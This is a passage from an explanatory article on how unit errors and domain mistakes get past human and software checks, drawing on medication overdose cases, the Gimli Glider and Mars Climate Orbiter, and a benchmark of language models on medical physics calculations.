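# Checking AI-assisted professional work for unit errors and domain mistakes

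## What unit errors and domain mistakes are, and why software misses them

A unit error is a number attached to the wrong unit, or used without the conversion it needs. A domain mistake is an error that takes knowledge of the field to spot, such as a formula without a needed correction or a rule meant for other patients. Both occur wherever people work with technical figures, including engineering offices, consultancies and hospitals. Professionals now use AI tools to calculate doses, draft records, check figures and answer technical questions. Many of these tools are language models, which generate text from patterns learned in training, and they present wrong figures in the same fluent prose as right ones.

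Unit errors vary widely in size. Reading milligrams as kilograms gives an error of a factor of one million, and reading micrograms as milligrams gives a factor of one thousand. Confusing pounds with kilograms gives a factor of only 2.2, but it often leaves a dose that still looks reasonable. A single misread letter can cause a unit error. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices warns in its *List of Error-Prone Abbreviations, Symbols, and Dose Designations* (2024) that readers mistake "ng" (nanogram) for "mg", a millionfold error, and "µg" for "mg", a thousandfold one. A "U" for units can also look like a zero, turning 4 units into 40.

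A quantity is a number multiplied by a unit, and both are needed to interpret it, as *A Theory of Conversion Relations for Prefixed Units of Measure* (2022) points out. Doses of 0.5 mg and 500 micrograms contain the same amount of drug, but a program that stores only "0.5" or "500" has lost the unit that a checker needs.

### Eight kinds of error, by what a checker must know

Errors of the same size can demand very different knowledge from the person checking. In December 2025 the manufacturer AirLife recalled an edition of the Broselow tape, a colour-coded strip that emergency staff use to turn a child's length into ready-calculated drug doses. FDA's *Emergency Response Safety Kit Recall*, a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes three faults:

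- The tape gave vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, as 0.1 mg/mL instead of 0.1 mg/kg. A reader who expects a dose by weight can see that "per mL" is the wrong kind of quantity.
- A reference table on the tape gave flumazenil, which reverses certain sedatives, as 0.1 mg/kg instead of 0.01 mg/kg. The colour-coded sections had the right dose, so anyone who compared the two parts could have found the error without knowing any pharmacology.
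- The tape gave ketamine for pain relief as 1 mg/kg, ten times the proper dose for a child. But 1 mg/kg can be a sedating dose of the same drug, and the figure looks wrong only to someone who knows that the two uses need different amounts.

An ISMP alert of November 20, 2025 named the vecuronium and flumazenil errors. *Action Needed to Address Incorrect Information on the Broselow Rainbow Tape* (2026), a joint notice from ISMP and two pharmacy associations, ASHP and PPA, mentions the ketamine error only with the December recall. That order may be chance, but it would also be expected if the ketamine figure was the hardest to recognise.

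Sorted by what a checker must know to see them, the errors fall into eight classes.

| Error | Example | What a checker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | An order for 50 micrograms goes out as 50 mg | Which unit belongs there |
| Missed conversion | A weight in pounds goes unchanged into a per-kilogram formula | Which unit the formula takes, and which unit the source used |
| Decimal slip | 2.5 mg becomes 25 mg | The usual size of the value |
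| Rate mistaken for total | A child gets the whole day's amount at each of three doses | Whether the figure is per kilogram, per dose or per day |
| Wrong input | A calculation uses yesterday's blood result | The facts of the case, from outside the calculation |
| Wrong convention | 100 mg of a drug's salt counts as 100 mg of the drug itself | What people in the field mean by the figure |
| Missing correction | A kidney formula for a woman lacks the factor for women | The complete formula, and whom it covers |
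| Omitted information | An order names a drug and a dose but no route | What a complete entry contains |

A decimal slip is a misplaced or lost decimal point, which makes a value ten, a hundred or more times too large or too small. Mistaking a rate for a total means using a value per kilogram, per dose or per day as the whole amount, or the reverse. Such mistakes are easy to make with drugs because reference books state amounts both per dose and per day. Stewart (2018), in *Focus on Error Prevention*, a column for pharmacists, compares "10mg/kg q12h" (every twelve hours) with "10mg/kg/day" to be given at twelve-hour intervals; the first is twice as much drug as the second. NSCC's nursing textbook *Calculating Medication Doses Based on Weight* uses the example of a 20 kg child and a safe range of 20 to 40 mg/kg/day. The child can have 400 to 800 mg a day, or 133 to 267 mg per dose if there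 are three doses a day. Anyone who took 400 to 800 mg as the range for one dose would triple the amount.

Errors also compound. NHA's *When Bad Math Makes its Mark* describes a baby who weighs about 13.3 pounds and needs an antibiotic usually dosed at 25 mg/kg per day, split into two doses. The prescriber multiplies 25 by 13.3, gets 333 mg, and orders that amount every twelve hours. Using pounds instead of kilograms inflates the dose by a factor of 2.2, and giving the full daily amount twice a day doubles that, so the baby would get about 4.4 times the right dose.

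A wrong input is harder to find because every later step can be correct. Relias Media's *Pediatric Corner* reports that a distraught mother gave an emergency department the weight of one of her older children instead of her daughter's, and staff used it to calculate the girl's insulin dose before someone caught the error. Staff could have found the error by weighing the girl, but not by rechecking the arithmetic, which would have given the same wrong dose.

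Differing conventions cause trouble when two people use the same unit for different things. Medical Algorithms' *Dose Calculation Formulas* summarises a list of dosing errors compiled by Lesar of the Albany Medical Center. One is confusing a drug with its salt, the compound in which a manufacturer may supply it. If the drug makes up four-fifths of the salt by weight, 100 mg of salt contains 80 mg of drug, and both figures are correct. Engineers meet the same problem with altitude, which they can measure in metres above the ground or above sea level.

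Another reason omissions are hard to catch is that nothing on the page is wrong. *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU* classifies a prescription as having omitted information if it lacks the dose, route, frequency or diluent (the fluid used to dilute the drug). When a language model does a calculation, an omission can be hidden because the reader still sees a finished number. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists among language models' calculation errors cases where the calculation proceeds without a required input, such as the patient's weight.

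Wrong conventions and missing corrections are usually domain mistakes, as are many omissions. A domain mistake need not involve a number. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes work by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues on OpenEvidence, an AI tool for physicians. They found wrong dosing advice for a heart drug and a summary of research that did not apply to a question about managing miscarriage. To notice the second mistake, a reader has to know which patients and treatments the research covers.

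### What the units can show and what they cannot

Dimensional analysis means carrying the units through a calculation to see whether the answer comes out in the right kind of unit. Take a drug dosed at 10 mg for each kilogram of body weight, and a child of 10 kg, or about 22 pounds:

- Correct: 10 mg/kg × 10 kg = 100 mg. The kilograms cancel and milligrams remain.
- Missed conversion: 10 mg/kg × 22 lb = 220 mg·lb/kg. Pounds and kilograms remain in the answer, so somebody has left out a step.
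- Decimal slip: 100 mg/kg × 10 kg = 1,000 mg. The kilograms cancel here too.

"100 mg" and "1,000 mg" have the same unit, so a unit check passes both. Only a plausibility check (often called a sanity check), a quick test of whether a result has a believable size, can distinguish them.

A unit check also misses an omitted correction factor. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. It takes 140 minus the patient's age, multiplies by weight in kilograms, and divides by 72 times the creatinine level in mg/dL; for a woman, the clinician multiplies the result by 0.85. For a woman of 60 who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.0 mg/dL, the complete formula gives about 57 mL per minute. Without the last step, it gives about 67. Because the factor 0.85 has no unit, omitting it changes the value but not the unit. A plausibility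 check is little help either, since both values are believable, so the checker has to know that the factor exists.

Software can miss unit errors that a person would catch by writing out the units. Pounds and kilograms are different units of the same dimension, mass. A person who writes "lb/kg" sees that the units do not cancel, but a program that compares only dimensions treats them as mass over mass and accepts 220 as a number of milligrams. *SA4U* (2022), a paper on finding unit errors in program code, identifies this limit in earlier tools, which analysed a measurement's dimension but ignored its specific unit. Such a tool would also accept milligrams in place of micrograms.

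### Why software lets errors through

Most software does not check dimensions. Most high-level programming languages have no built-in check, according to *A new advance on dimensional-aware scalar, vector and matrix operations in C++* (2022). Programmers work with plain numbers and have to remember what each one means. Scientists have long checked units on paper. But scientific programmers have not adopted formal unit checking, according to *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024), despite many proposed systems and the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter to a mix-up of imperial and metric units.

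Software probably misses unit errors partly because declaring units takes work. *Ensuring Spreadsheet Integrity with Model Master* (2008) describes a system in which a user could declare that costs are in thousands of pounds, so that the software could flag a mismatch. The paper acknowledges that using units consistently may be too wordy for users, because even a function that squares a number needs a declaration that it takes centimetres and returns square centimetres. It also retells an Oxford story about John Keble, whose accounts for Oriel College showed an inexplicable deficiency of between £1800 and £1900. Adding a nineteenth-century year to a column of pounds would produce an error of that size.

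Without units, software can test only whether an entry is valid in form. A numeric field accepts any number. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes an infusion prescribed at 0.03 mL per hour but programmed into the pump at 0.3, which is also valid in form. Errors can still get through when there is a unit field. Pharmacy Times' *Scrutinize Levothyroxine Prescriptions* describes an order for a thyroid drug in which the prescriber chose a product measured in micrograms, then changed the dose to 0.5 and the unit to milligrams. Both fields were filled in properly, but the order was for 500 micrograms instead of the correct 50. Language models' answers can have the same problem. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) discusses unit conversions that are off by an exact power of ten, and notes that a syntax check alone would not catch a wrong value in the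 right format.

Many programs therefore add a range check, but the range has to be wide enough for every legitimate entry. If a hospital sets one upper limit for all patients, and that limit allows 1,000 mg for a large adult, the software will also accept 1,000 mg for a 10 kg child who should have 100 mg. A limit per kilogram is better, but if it allowed doses for sedation as well as pain relief, it would still accept the ketamine figure on the Broselow tape. Tests of AI tools can have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that MedCalc-Bench, a standard set of medical calculation problems, originally counted any final answer within 5 per cent of the reference as correct, so a faulty chain of steps could pass if it ended near the right number.

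A narrower range needs more information, such as the patient's weight or age, and any error in that information carries over into the range. If the recorded weight is a sibling's, the program computes a limit for the sibling, and the wrong dose falls within it. Language models can also carry errors forward from a half-finished calculation. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) calls it "unit error propagation" when a model accepts a wrong intermediate value, converts it further and reports the result, though some models resist this. Sometimes the software itself supplies the bad input. Patient Safety Solutions, a site on medical error, describes a zinc order in which a template defaulted to milligrams instead of micrograms, would not have let the prescriber change the unit, and produced no warning.

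A correct warning may not prevent an error, because users can sometimes override it. Software can block an out-of-range entry (a hard limit) or warn the user and allow an override (a soft limit). Soft limits exist because unusual doses are sometimes right, but people also override them for bad reasons. In a discussion of tenfold errors, Patient Safety Solutions lists overrides of alerts on delivery devices among the frequent causes. ECRI's *Action Needed to Address Risk with Custom and Multi-Chamber Bag Parenteral Nutrition*, on feeding patients by vein, recommends both kinds of limit and regular review of the overrides.

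### Terms for judging a check

Two numbers describe how well a checker works, whether it is a person or a program. The detection rate is the share of wrong items that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that it flags. Suppose 1,000 orders contain 10 errors, and a program flags 9 of them along with 99 of the 990 correct orders. Its detection rate is 90 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, but only 9 of the 108 warnings that staff see, or one in twelve, are real. Staff might therefore start dismissing the warnings without reading them.

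In everyday work nobody can calculate the detection rate directly, because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. An auditor can instead measure how often checkers find planted errors, which are known errors put into material on purpose. If the auditor changes ten doses in a file and reviewers flag seven of them, their detection rate for that sort of error is 70 per cent, though it may differ for other sorts.

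An independent check means working out the answer again without seeing the first result, using a different method and different data where possible. Stewart recommends that pharmacists have a second person do the calculation without knowing the first result. Different data matter because two people who start from the same wrong weight will agree. Consulting two sources can also fail if the same person reads both. In a case from the Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007), a pharmacist looked up an infant's penicillin dose in two places and misread 50,000 units/kg as 500,000 in both.

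Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without enough scrutiny. A pharmacist who sees no warning may assume an order has been checked, when the software has confirmed only that the entry was a number within some range.

A generalist reviewer is a careful, numerate reader who is not a specialist in the field of the work. They can notice that "per mL" is written where "per kg" should be, or that two parts of a document disagree by a factor of ten. But if they have never seen a particular kidney formula, they probably won't notice that its 0.85 multiplier is missing, however carefully they read.

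## How past errors passed every check

Accident reports and court filings show how checks perform against errors that nobody planted. Five cases are documented well enough to trace the error from one check to the next. Two children died, one after an alleged tenfold overdose in Florida in 2024 and the other after a thirteenfold overdose in New Zealand in 2025. A teenager in San Francisco survived a 39-fold overdose in 2013. An Air Canada jet ran out of fuel in mid-flight in 1983, but everyone aboard survived. NASA lost an uncrewed spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in 1999. No one has reported that generative AI caused any of these errors. Three happened before such tools were in use, and no account of the other two mentions one.

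### Florida, 2024: 1.5 mmol becomes 15

Almost everything publicly known about the death of De'Markus Page comes from his mother's November 2025 lawsuit, which gives only her side. UF Health, which runs the hospital, declined to comment on the litigation, according to The Independent's *Family claims their toddler died after hospital staff misread medication*. It had not yet responded in court when Mainstreet Daily News published *Mother files wrongful death suit after toddler overdose at UF Health*.

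On March 2, 2024, staff at Shands Children's Hospital in Gainesville ordered 1.5 mmol of oral potassium phosphate twice a day for a two-year-old boy with a viral illness and a dangerously low potassium level. (A millimole, or mmol, measures a substance by number of particles, not weight.) The complaint, as quoted in Law&Crime's *Hospital staff killed 2-year-old after 'deleting a critical decimal point'* (2025), alleges that a doctor placed a new order at 11:01 the next morning for 15 mmol twice a day. It also alleges that the boy's potassium had returned to normal that morning and that he was already getting potassium from an intravenous drip and from Pedialyte, a rehydration drink.

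He weighed 21 pounds, or about 9.5 kg, which gives these doses per kilogram:

- March 2 order: 1.5 mmol ÷ 9.5 kg = 0.16 mmol/kg
- March 3 order: 15 mmol ÷ 9.5 kg = 1.6 mmol/kg

He allegedly received the larger dose twice in six and a half hours, a little over 3 mmol/kg in all.

According to a lawsuit described in NTD's *Florida Mother Sues Hospital Over Toddler's Fatal Medication Error* (2025), the hospital's pharmacy system issued a "Red Flag" warning about the dose, but five pharmacists and numerous supervising physicians allegedly missed the error. The published allegations don't establish why the warning failed. The system may have had only a soft limit that someone clicked past, or each pharmacist may have relied on the others' checks.

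Another possible check was a blood test between the first dose, at 2 pm, and the second, at 8:28 pm. It would probably have shown the boy's potassium rising. The complaint says that nobody was monitoring his electrolytes. A family press release, printed in Alachua Chronicle's *Family of two-year-old special needs child files lawsuit against Shands Children's Hospital*, adds that he was not on a heart monitor. His potassium rose from 2.9 on arrival to 7.8 within half an hour of the second dose, and his heart stopped at 9:02 pm. Doctors restarted it but allegedly took more than 20 minutes to secure his airway. He had severe brain damage and died on March 18.

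If the complaint describes the two orders correctly, comparing the new order with the previous day's would have stopped the error. A tenfold overnight increase needs a reason, and the latest blood result pointed towards a smaller dose. The amounts and times should be easy to confirm from hospital records, but it will be harder to establish what each person saw and why they let the order through.

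### New Zealand, 2025: one tablet instead of a thirteenth

In July 2025, another child's phosphate dose was wrong, this time because of an error in converting millimoles to tablets. Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator, describes the events in its *Pharmacy Practice Case Summary* (2026).

A hospital prescribed an eight-week-old baby 1.2 mmol of phosphorus twice a day, from effervescent tablets. One tablet contains 500 mg of phosphorus, or 16.1 mmol, so each dose was about a thirteenth of a tablet, which is too small a piece to cut. The official guidance is to dissolve one tablet in 16 mL of water, which gives almost exactly 1 mmol per mL, then draw up 1.2 mL and discard the rest.

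An intern pharmacist at a community pharmacy produced a label reading "Take one tablet twice daily. Dissolve in a large glass of water". This raised a baby's dose from 1.2 mmol to 16.1 mmol, a 13.4-fold error. A trainee technician dispensed the prescription, and a pharmacist missed the error in the final check. Nobody at the pharmacy went through the instructions with the caregiver who collected the medicine, so another chance to catch the error was missed. The baby became unwell, was admitted to hospital and died.

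Medsafe considers the pharmacist's checking the primary root cause and lists a busy pharmacy among the contributory factors. The label may have been easy to approve because it gave the prescribed tablet and frequency, and a checker who compared only those would have found no discrepancy. Comparing the amounts took more work because the prescription gave the dose in millimoles and the label gave it in tablets.

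Dividing 16.1 by 1.2 would have exposed the error, and so would considering the patient's age. The prescription form gave the child's age in weeks, and an eight-week-old cannot drink a large glass of water. A generalist could have noticed this without knowing what a millimole is. Medsafe's summary covers only the pharmacy's conduct, so it leaves open whether the hospital could have prevented the error by stating the dilution on the prescription.

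### San Francisco, 2013: 160 mg becomes 160 mg per kilogram

Software handled much more of the work at UCSF, the University of California's medical centre in San Francisco. Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections, came in for a colonoscopy on July 26, 2013. The admission was supposed to be routine, according to O'Reilly's *The Error*, a chapter of *The Digital Doctor* in which Robert Wachter, a senior physician at the hospital, reconstructs the case.

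Garcia should have had 160 mg of the antibiotic Septra, which is one tablet. The order went into the record system as 160 mg/kg. A total had become a rate, and the software multiplied it by the patient's weight. *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, a review of the book, puts the result at 38½ tablets, which implies a weight of about 38.5 kg:

160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg = 38½ tablets of 160 mg

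Because the right dose was a single tablet, the number of tablets came out equal to his weight in kilograms. The order then met five safeguards:

- Alerts. The resident in charge of the case found the system's alerts a constant nuisance, according to O'Reilly's *The Doctor*, another chapter of the book. Even giving Tylenol to a feverish child every four hours set one off, so a warning about a huge overdose had to compete with many that meant nothing.
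- A pharmacist. Pharmacists worked with the same flood of warnings. Wachter's series *The Overdose* (2015) describes both professions as learning to ignore them.
- A dispensing robot. It could count out exactly the number of tablets in the order, but an accurate count is no protection when the order is wrong.
- A bar code. When the nurse scanned the first tablet, the system confirmed that the intended dose was 39.
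- The nurse. Brooke Levitt, who had been at the hospital for ten months, thought the dose seemed like a lot.

Levitt came closest to stopping the error. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) recounts that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and decided not to. Then she scanned the tablet, and the confirmation seemed to settle the matter. She wondered whether Garcia was in some research programme, which would have explained the number of tablets. Her trust in the scan looks like automation bias, but it was also a reasonable mistake about what the scan tested. A bar code can show that the tablets match the order, but not whether the order is right.

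Garcia swallowed all the tablets, which had filled half a cup. Just past midnight he complained of numbness and tingling, and he later had a seizure. He survived, and *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015) calls the episode a near-death experience.

Asking how many tablets one dose should be would have prevented this error. Levitt more or less made that check, and the number struck her as wrong. The next step failed because the only person she thought of asking was busy and the machine was in front of her. A call to the doctor who wrote the order would have told her what the doctor had meant, which no scan contained.

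Wachter, as quoted in Telecare Aware's *Weekend Must Read*, thinks the chain of events could never have happened in the age of paper. He is probably right about this slip, since a doctor who writes "160 mg" by hand has no unit field to get wrong. But people working on paper can repeat an error as exactly as a robot does, as an airline crew did in 1983.

### Gimli, 1983: pounds taken for kilograms

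On July 23, 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 flying from Montreal to Edmonton via Ottawa ran out of fuel. The captain, who was also a glider pilot, glided it to a landing on a disused military airfield at Gimli, Manitoba. Nobody died, and the airline had the aircraft repaired, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 767-233 C-GAUN, Saturday 23 July 1983*. *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (Lockwood, 1985) goes through the fuel calculation line by line.

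The crew should never have had to make that calculation. The aircraft's fuel gauges depended on a processor with two channels, and a technician in Edmonton had got the gauges working by switching off the faulty channel. In Montreal, another technician switched it back on for a test, which blanked the gauges. The fueller's arrival then distracted him, and he forgot to switch it off again. Air Canada's minimum equipment list required at least two of the three gauges to work, so the aircraft should have stayed on the ground. The captain read the rule, but he had misunderstood the previous captain and thought the aircraft had been flying with blank gauges since the day before. He also believed that maintenance had cleared it to fly.

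Ground staff therefore had to measure the fuel manually. They read its depth in centimetres from measuring sticks under the wings and looked up the volume in litres in a table. To convert litres to kilograms they needed a conversion factor, and the fueller supplied 1.77 as the "specific gravity". Specific gravity is a ratio without a unit, about 0.8 for jet fuel, whereas 1.77 was the weight of a litre in pounds. That figure was right for most of Air Canada's fleet, which still used pounds, but the new 767 used kilograms.

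The flight plan required at least 22,300 kg. Lockwood's reconstruction of what the crew and technicians probably did, next to the correct working, runs as follows:

| Step | Probable working in Montreal | Correct working |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel in the tanks | 3,924 + 3,758 = 7,682 litres | 7,682 litres |
| Weight of that fuel | 7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597 "kg" (really pounds) | 7,682 × 1.77 ÷ 2.2 = 6,180 kg |
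| Weight still to add | 22,300 − 13,597 = 8,703 "kg" | 22,300 − 6,180 = 16,120 kg |
| Litres to pump | 8,703 ÷ 1.77 = 4,916 litres | 16,120 ÷ 1.77 × 2.2 = 20,036 litres |

The wrong factor caused two errors. It made the fuel already on board appear 2.2 times heavier than it was, and it did the same for each litre still to be added. The fueller rounded the result up to 5,000 litres, a quarter of what the flight needed.

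After fuelling, the technicians took another reading as a check. The tanks should then have held about 12,700 litres, and 12,700 × 1.77 is about 22,500, slightly more than the flight plan required. The true weight was only about 10,200 kg. The check was bound to succeed because it multiplied by the same factor the crew had just divided by. The captain also checked the arithmetic himself on a circular slide rule and rightly pronounced it correct.

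In Ottawa the crew asked for a fresh measurement. A technician gave the captain a volume of 11,430 litres, the fueller supplied a factor of 1.78, and the captain worked out a little over 20,000. That agreed with the Montreal figure, allowing for the fuel burned on the way, so nobody was alarmed. Both calculations used a factor that converted litres to pounds, so their agreement didn't show that the factor was right, though it must have looked like strong confirmation because different technicians had taken new readings at a different airport. One of the Ottawa technicians remembered the result as "units of fuel", and the other testified that the captain never said what the number represented.

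The technician who had blanked the gauges suspected that someone would have to divide the result roughly in half to get kilograms, but he ran out of paper and left the calculation to the others. The airline's flight operations manual had the complete formula, including the division by 2.2, and gave the specific gravity of the fuel as 0.80. Anyone who opened the manual would have seen that this figure conflicted with 1.77.

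That same morning in Edmonton, another crew had checked the fuel on the same aircraft correctly. The fueller there regularly converted kilograms to litres to know how much remained in his truck, and the captain knew from experience that the factor should be around 0.8. He and his first officer spent about a minute and a half on the check. So the method could work under time pressure, as long as somebody knew roughly what the factor should be.

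Someone who had never seen the conversion factor could still have caught the error. A litre of water weighs one kilogram and jet fuel is lighter than water, so 7,682 litres of fuel must weigh less than 7,682 kg, and the answer of 13,597 kg was impossible. Writing out the units would also have worked, since 7,682 litres × 1.77 pounds per litre gives pounds, not kilograms.

Lockwood calls it simplistic to blame the accident on a metric mix-up, and his evidence supports him. Nobody in Montreal had been trained to convert litres to kilograms, and after the accident the airline and the pilots' association disagreed about whose job it had been. Four people helped with the calculation, but none of them was responsible for the answer. Air Canada later simplified the charts for converting stick readings, according to the Board of Inquiry's *Recommendations*, and removed the term "specific gravity"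 from its fuel form.

### Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999: pound-force seconds taken for newton seconds

The crew at Gimli had only a few minutes between flights, but the navigators of Mars Climate Orbiter had months, and for much of that time they knew their numbers did not agree. The spacecraft cost $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. Lockheed Martin built it, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it.

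The spacecraft used spinning flywheels to keep itself steady and occasionally fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path, so the navigators had to know the push's impulse, which is force multiplied by time. A program on the ground was supposed to report the impulse in newton seconds (N·s) but reported it in pound-force seconds (lbf·s). One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so JPL's software would underestimate each push by a factor of 4.45. For example, it would read a push of 10 lbf·s, which is 44.5 N·s, as 10 N·s.

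A written specification required newton seconds, and testing against it should have caught the error before launch. But neither the programmers nor the testers used the specification properly, according to NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009). NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found no sign that anyone had tested the ground program from end to end.

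For the first four months after launch, the program's files had too many formatting errors for the navigators to use, so they made their own estimates. In April 1999 they began to receive files in the right format. Within a week they could see that something was wrong with the numbers, which seemed to understate the thrusters' effect.

Several things kept the navigators from finding the cause. They could measure the spacecraft's speed only along the line towards Earth, from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, and most of the thrusters' push was at right angles to that line. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, because of a design decision that nobody had told them about. They discussed the discrepancies by e-mail instead of reporting them in the project's formal anomaly system, so nobody was responsible for resolving them.

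As the spacecraft neared Mars, the estimates of its closest approach to the surface kept falling:

- 226 km: the planned altitude, which the last course correction on September 15 should have produced
- 150 to 170 km: the estimate during the following week
- 110 km: the lowest estimate about an hour before the spacecraft fired its main engine to enter orbit
- 80 km: the lowest altitude that NASA thought it could survive
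- 57 km: the altitude that navigators calculated afterwards, with the units corrected

Ordinary measurement noise should move the estimates up as well as down. A steady fall suggests an error in the model, and estimates that used only Doppler data had also consistently put the spacecraft closer to the planet. The team discussed using a spare course correction to raise the altitude, but they had not prepared or tested it and had no agreed criteria for when to use it. The signal disappeared on September 23. Six days later, after the navigators had consulted the spacecraft engineers, the team found the factor of 4.45.

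A better comparison was available throughout the flight, because the spacecraft's computer calculated the effect of each firing in the correct units and sent the result to Earth. The navigators did not learn this until long after launch. NASA's board thought that comparing those figures with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the problem. I would divide the onboard value by the ground value for one firing. The result should have been about 4.45, which an engineer could recognise as the number of newtons in a pound-force.

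An official statement soon after the loss, reproduced in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, blamed the checks and balances that missed the error more than the error itself. That seems fair, given how many people had noticed that the numbers didn't match.

### What the failed checks had in common

Automation played a part in four of the five cases. In San Francisco, and allegedly in Florida, staff entered orders into software that issued warnings but did not block the orders. The Mars error began in a computer program. At Gimli, the automatic gauges failed, and people relied on a calculation they had never practised. In the New Zealand case, Medsafe describes only human checks, which also failed. More software would not have been enough by itself, and neither would more people, since at least four people handled the numbers in Montreal and five pharmacists allegedly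 missed the error in the Florida order.

| Weakness | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| The check reused the wrong number | San Francisco: the bar-code system compared the tablets with the faulty order. Gimli: every recalculation used a factor in pounds |
| The check tested something other than the size of the value | San Francisco: the robot's count. Gimli: the captain's arithmetic. Mars: the file format |
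| A warning or rule did not stop the work | Florida: the alleged "Red Flag" warning. San Francisco: the alerts. Gimli: the rule on working gauges |
| Someone had doubts but did not get them resolved | San Francisco: the nurse. Gimli: the technician who thought of halving the result. Mars: the navigators |
| Information that could expose the error was within reach | Florida: the previous day's order. New Zealand: the baby's age. Gimli: the manual. Mars: the spacecraft's own figures |
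| People were busy or short of staff | New Zealand: the pharmacy. San Francisco: the head nurse. Gimli: crew and technicians before departure. Mars: a small navigation team covering three missions |

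## Testing an AI tool on the work it will do

Accidents expose a weak point in a calculation only after someone has relied on it. People who plan to use an AI tool can look for its weak points beforehand, by giving it work to which they already know the answers. A useful test has five steps:

1. Choose tasks from the work the tool will actually do.
2. Get the right answers from a source other than the tool.
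3. Decide how far an answer may lie from the reference and still count as right.
4. Repeat the tasks with different numbers and different wording.
5. Read the wrong answers and look for errors that recur.

Published scores can help narrow the choice of tools, but they are averages over many tasks, so a tool with a good average can still get one task wrong almost every time.

### A good average that hid one failure

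*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tests twelve language models on the calculations of medical physicists, the specialists who make sure a radiotherapy machine delivers the prescribed dose. The problems also cover medical imaging, radioactive drugs and the shielding of treatment rooms. Ten programs generate the problems by drawing realistic values at random, and each program has three levels. Level 1 is a basic calculation with all the data provided. Level 2 takes several steps and at least one unit conversion, and the model has to know the formula. Level 3 is the complete hand calculation a physicist would do for a clinical task.

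The models had to reply with a number and a unit, and they could not run code. A grading program converted the units and accepted answers within 0.5 to 2 per cent of the reference, depending on the task. The full test had 600 calculations, 20 for each program and level. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the two most expensive models, answered half of them.

| Model | Developer | Right, all levels | Right, level 3 |
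|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 93.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 93.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 89.0% | 79.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 85.7% | 73.5% |
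| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 84.8% | 65.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 76.5% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 33.3% | 12.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna have almost the same average, but on a group of 20 problems that ask for the monitor units in an isocentric treatment, GPT-6 Luna got 15 right and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got one. (A monitor unit is the machine's measure of how much radiation it has sent out, and the physicist calculates how many to set.) All 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's wrong answers match the result of omitting the inverse-square correction.

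The correction exists because radiation spreads out from its source, much as light does from a small lamp. At twice the distance the same beam covers four times the area, so each square centimetre gets a quarter as much. Small differences in distance matter too. In these problems the physicist has calibrated the machine with the surface of a water tank 100 cm from the source, and has specified the dose at a point slightly under the surface. For one common type of beam that point is 1.5 cm deep, or 101.5 cm from the source. In an isocentric treatment the machine turns around a point inside the patient that is exactly 100 cm from the source. That point is 1.5 cm closer than the calibration point, so each monitor unit delivers more there:

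(101.5 ÷ 100)² = 1.0302, or about 3 per cent more

One of the benchmark's public problems prescribes 180 centigrays (cGy, a unit of radiation dose) per session:

- Without the correction: 180 cGy ÷ 0.5678 cGy/MU = 317 MU
- With the correction: 180 cGy ÷ (0.5678 × 1.0302) cGy/MU = 307.7 MU

A hospital that set 317 would give the patient 3 per cent too much at every session. For higher-energy beams, the excess reaches 6.5 per cent. As with the missing 0.85 in the kidney formula, neither a unit check nor a plausibility check would reveal the omission.

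Claude Sonnet 5.5 seems to have applied a rule meant for other machines. In five of the 19 answers, it wrote that an isocentric treatment needs no inverse-square correction. That is true for a machine calibrated at the isocentre, but the problems state a different calibration. When Nusrat also ran the 20 problems at high reasoning effort, which lets the model work for longer before it answers, the model solved six and left out the correction in the other 14.

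This failure barely showed in the average because only 20 of the 600 problems were isocentric. Getting all of them wrong would lower a model's score by 3.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 38 wrong answers in total. Half of them were the same error repeated on isocentric problems, and it scored 96.7 per cent on the other 580. A department that used it only for isocentric treatments would get a right answer about one time in twenty.

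Even the four best models made some large, simple errors. The grader rejected nine of their 2,100 combined answers. Three were off by a factor of ten because of a misplaced decimal point, one left out the inverse-square correction, and one used a reference temperature from a different protocol. The other four rejections exposed faults in the problems.

All three slips occurred in the level 2 version of one task, which is to calculate a beam's dose from the raw readings of a measuring chamber. The four models had only 70 such problems, so the rate there was one in 23, compared with one in 700 overall. Three slips are too few for a reliable rate, but it is easy to see how a model could lose a power of ten in this task. With the readings from one public problem, leaving out the small corrections, the calculation is:

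15.2 billionths of a coulomb × 53.25 million grays per coulomb = 0.81 grays = 81 cGy

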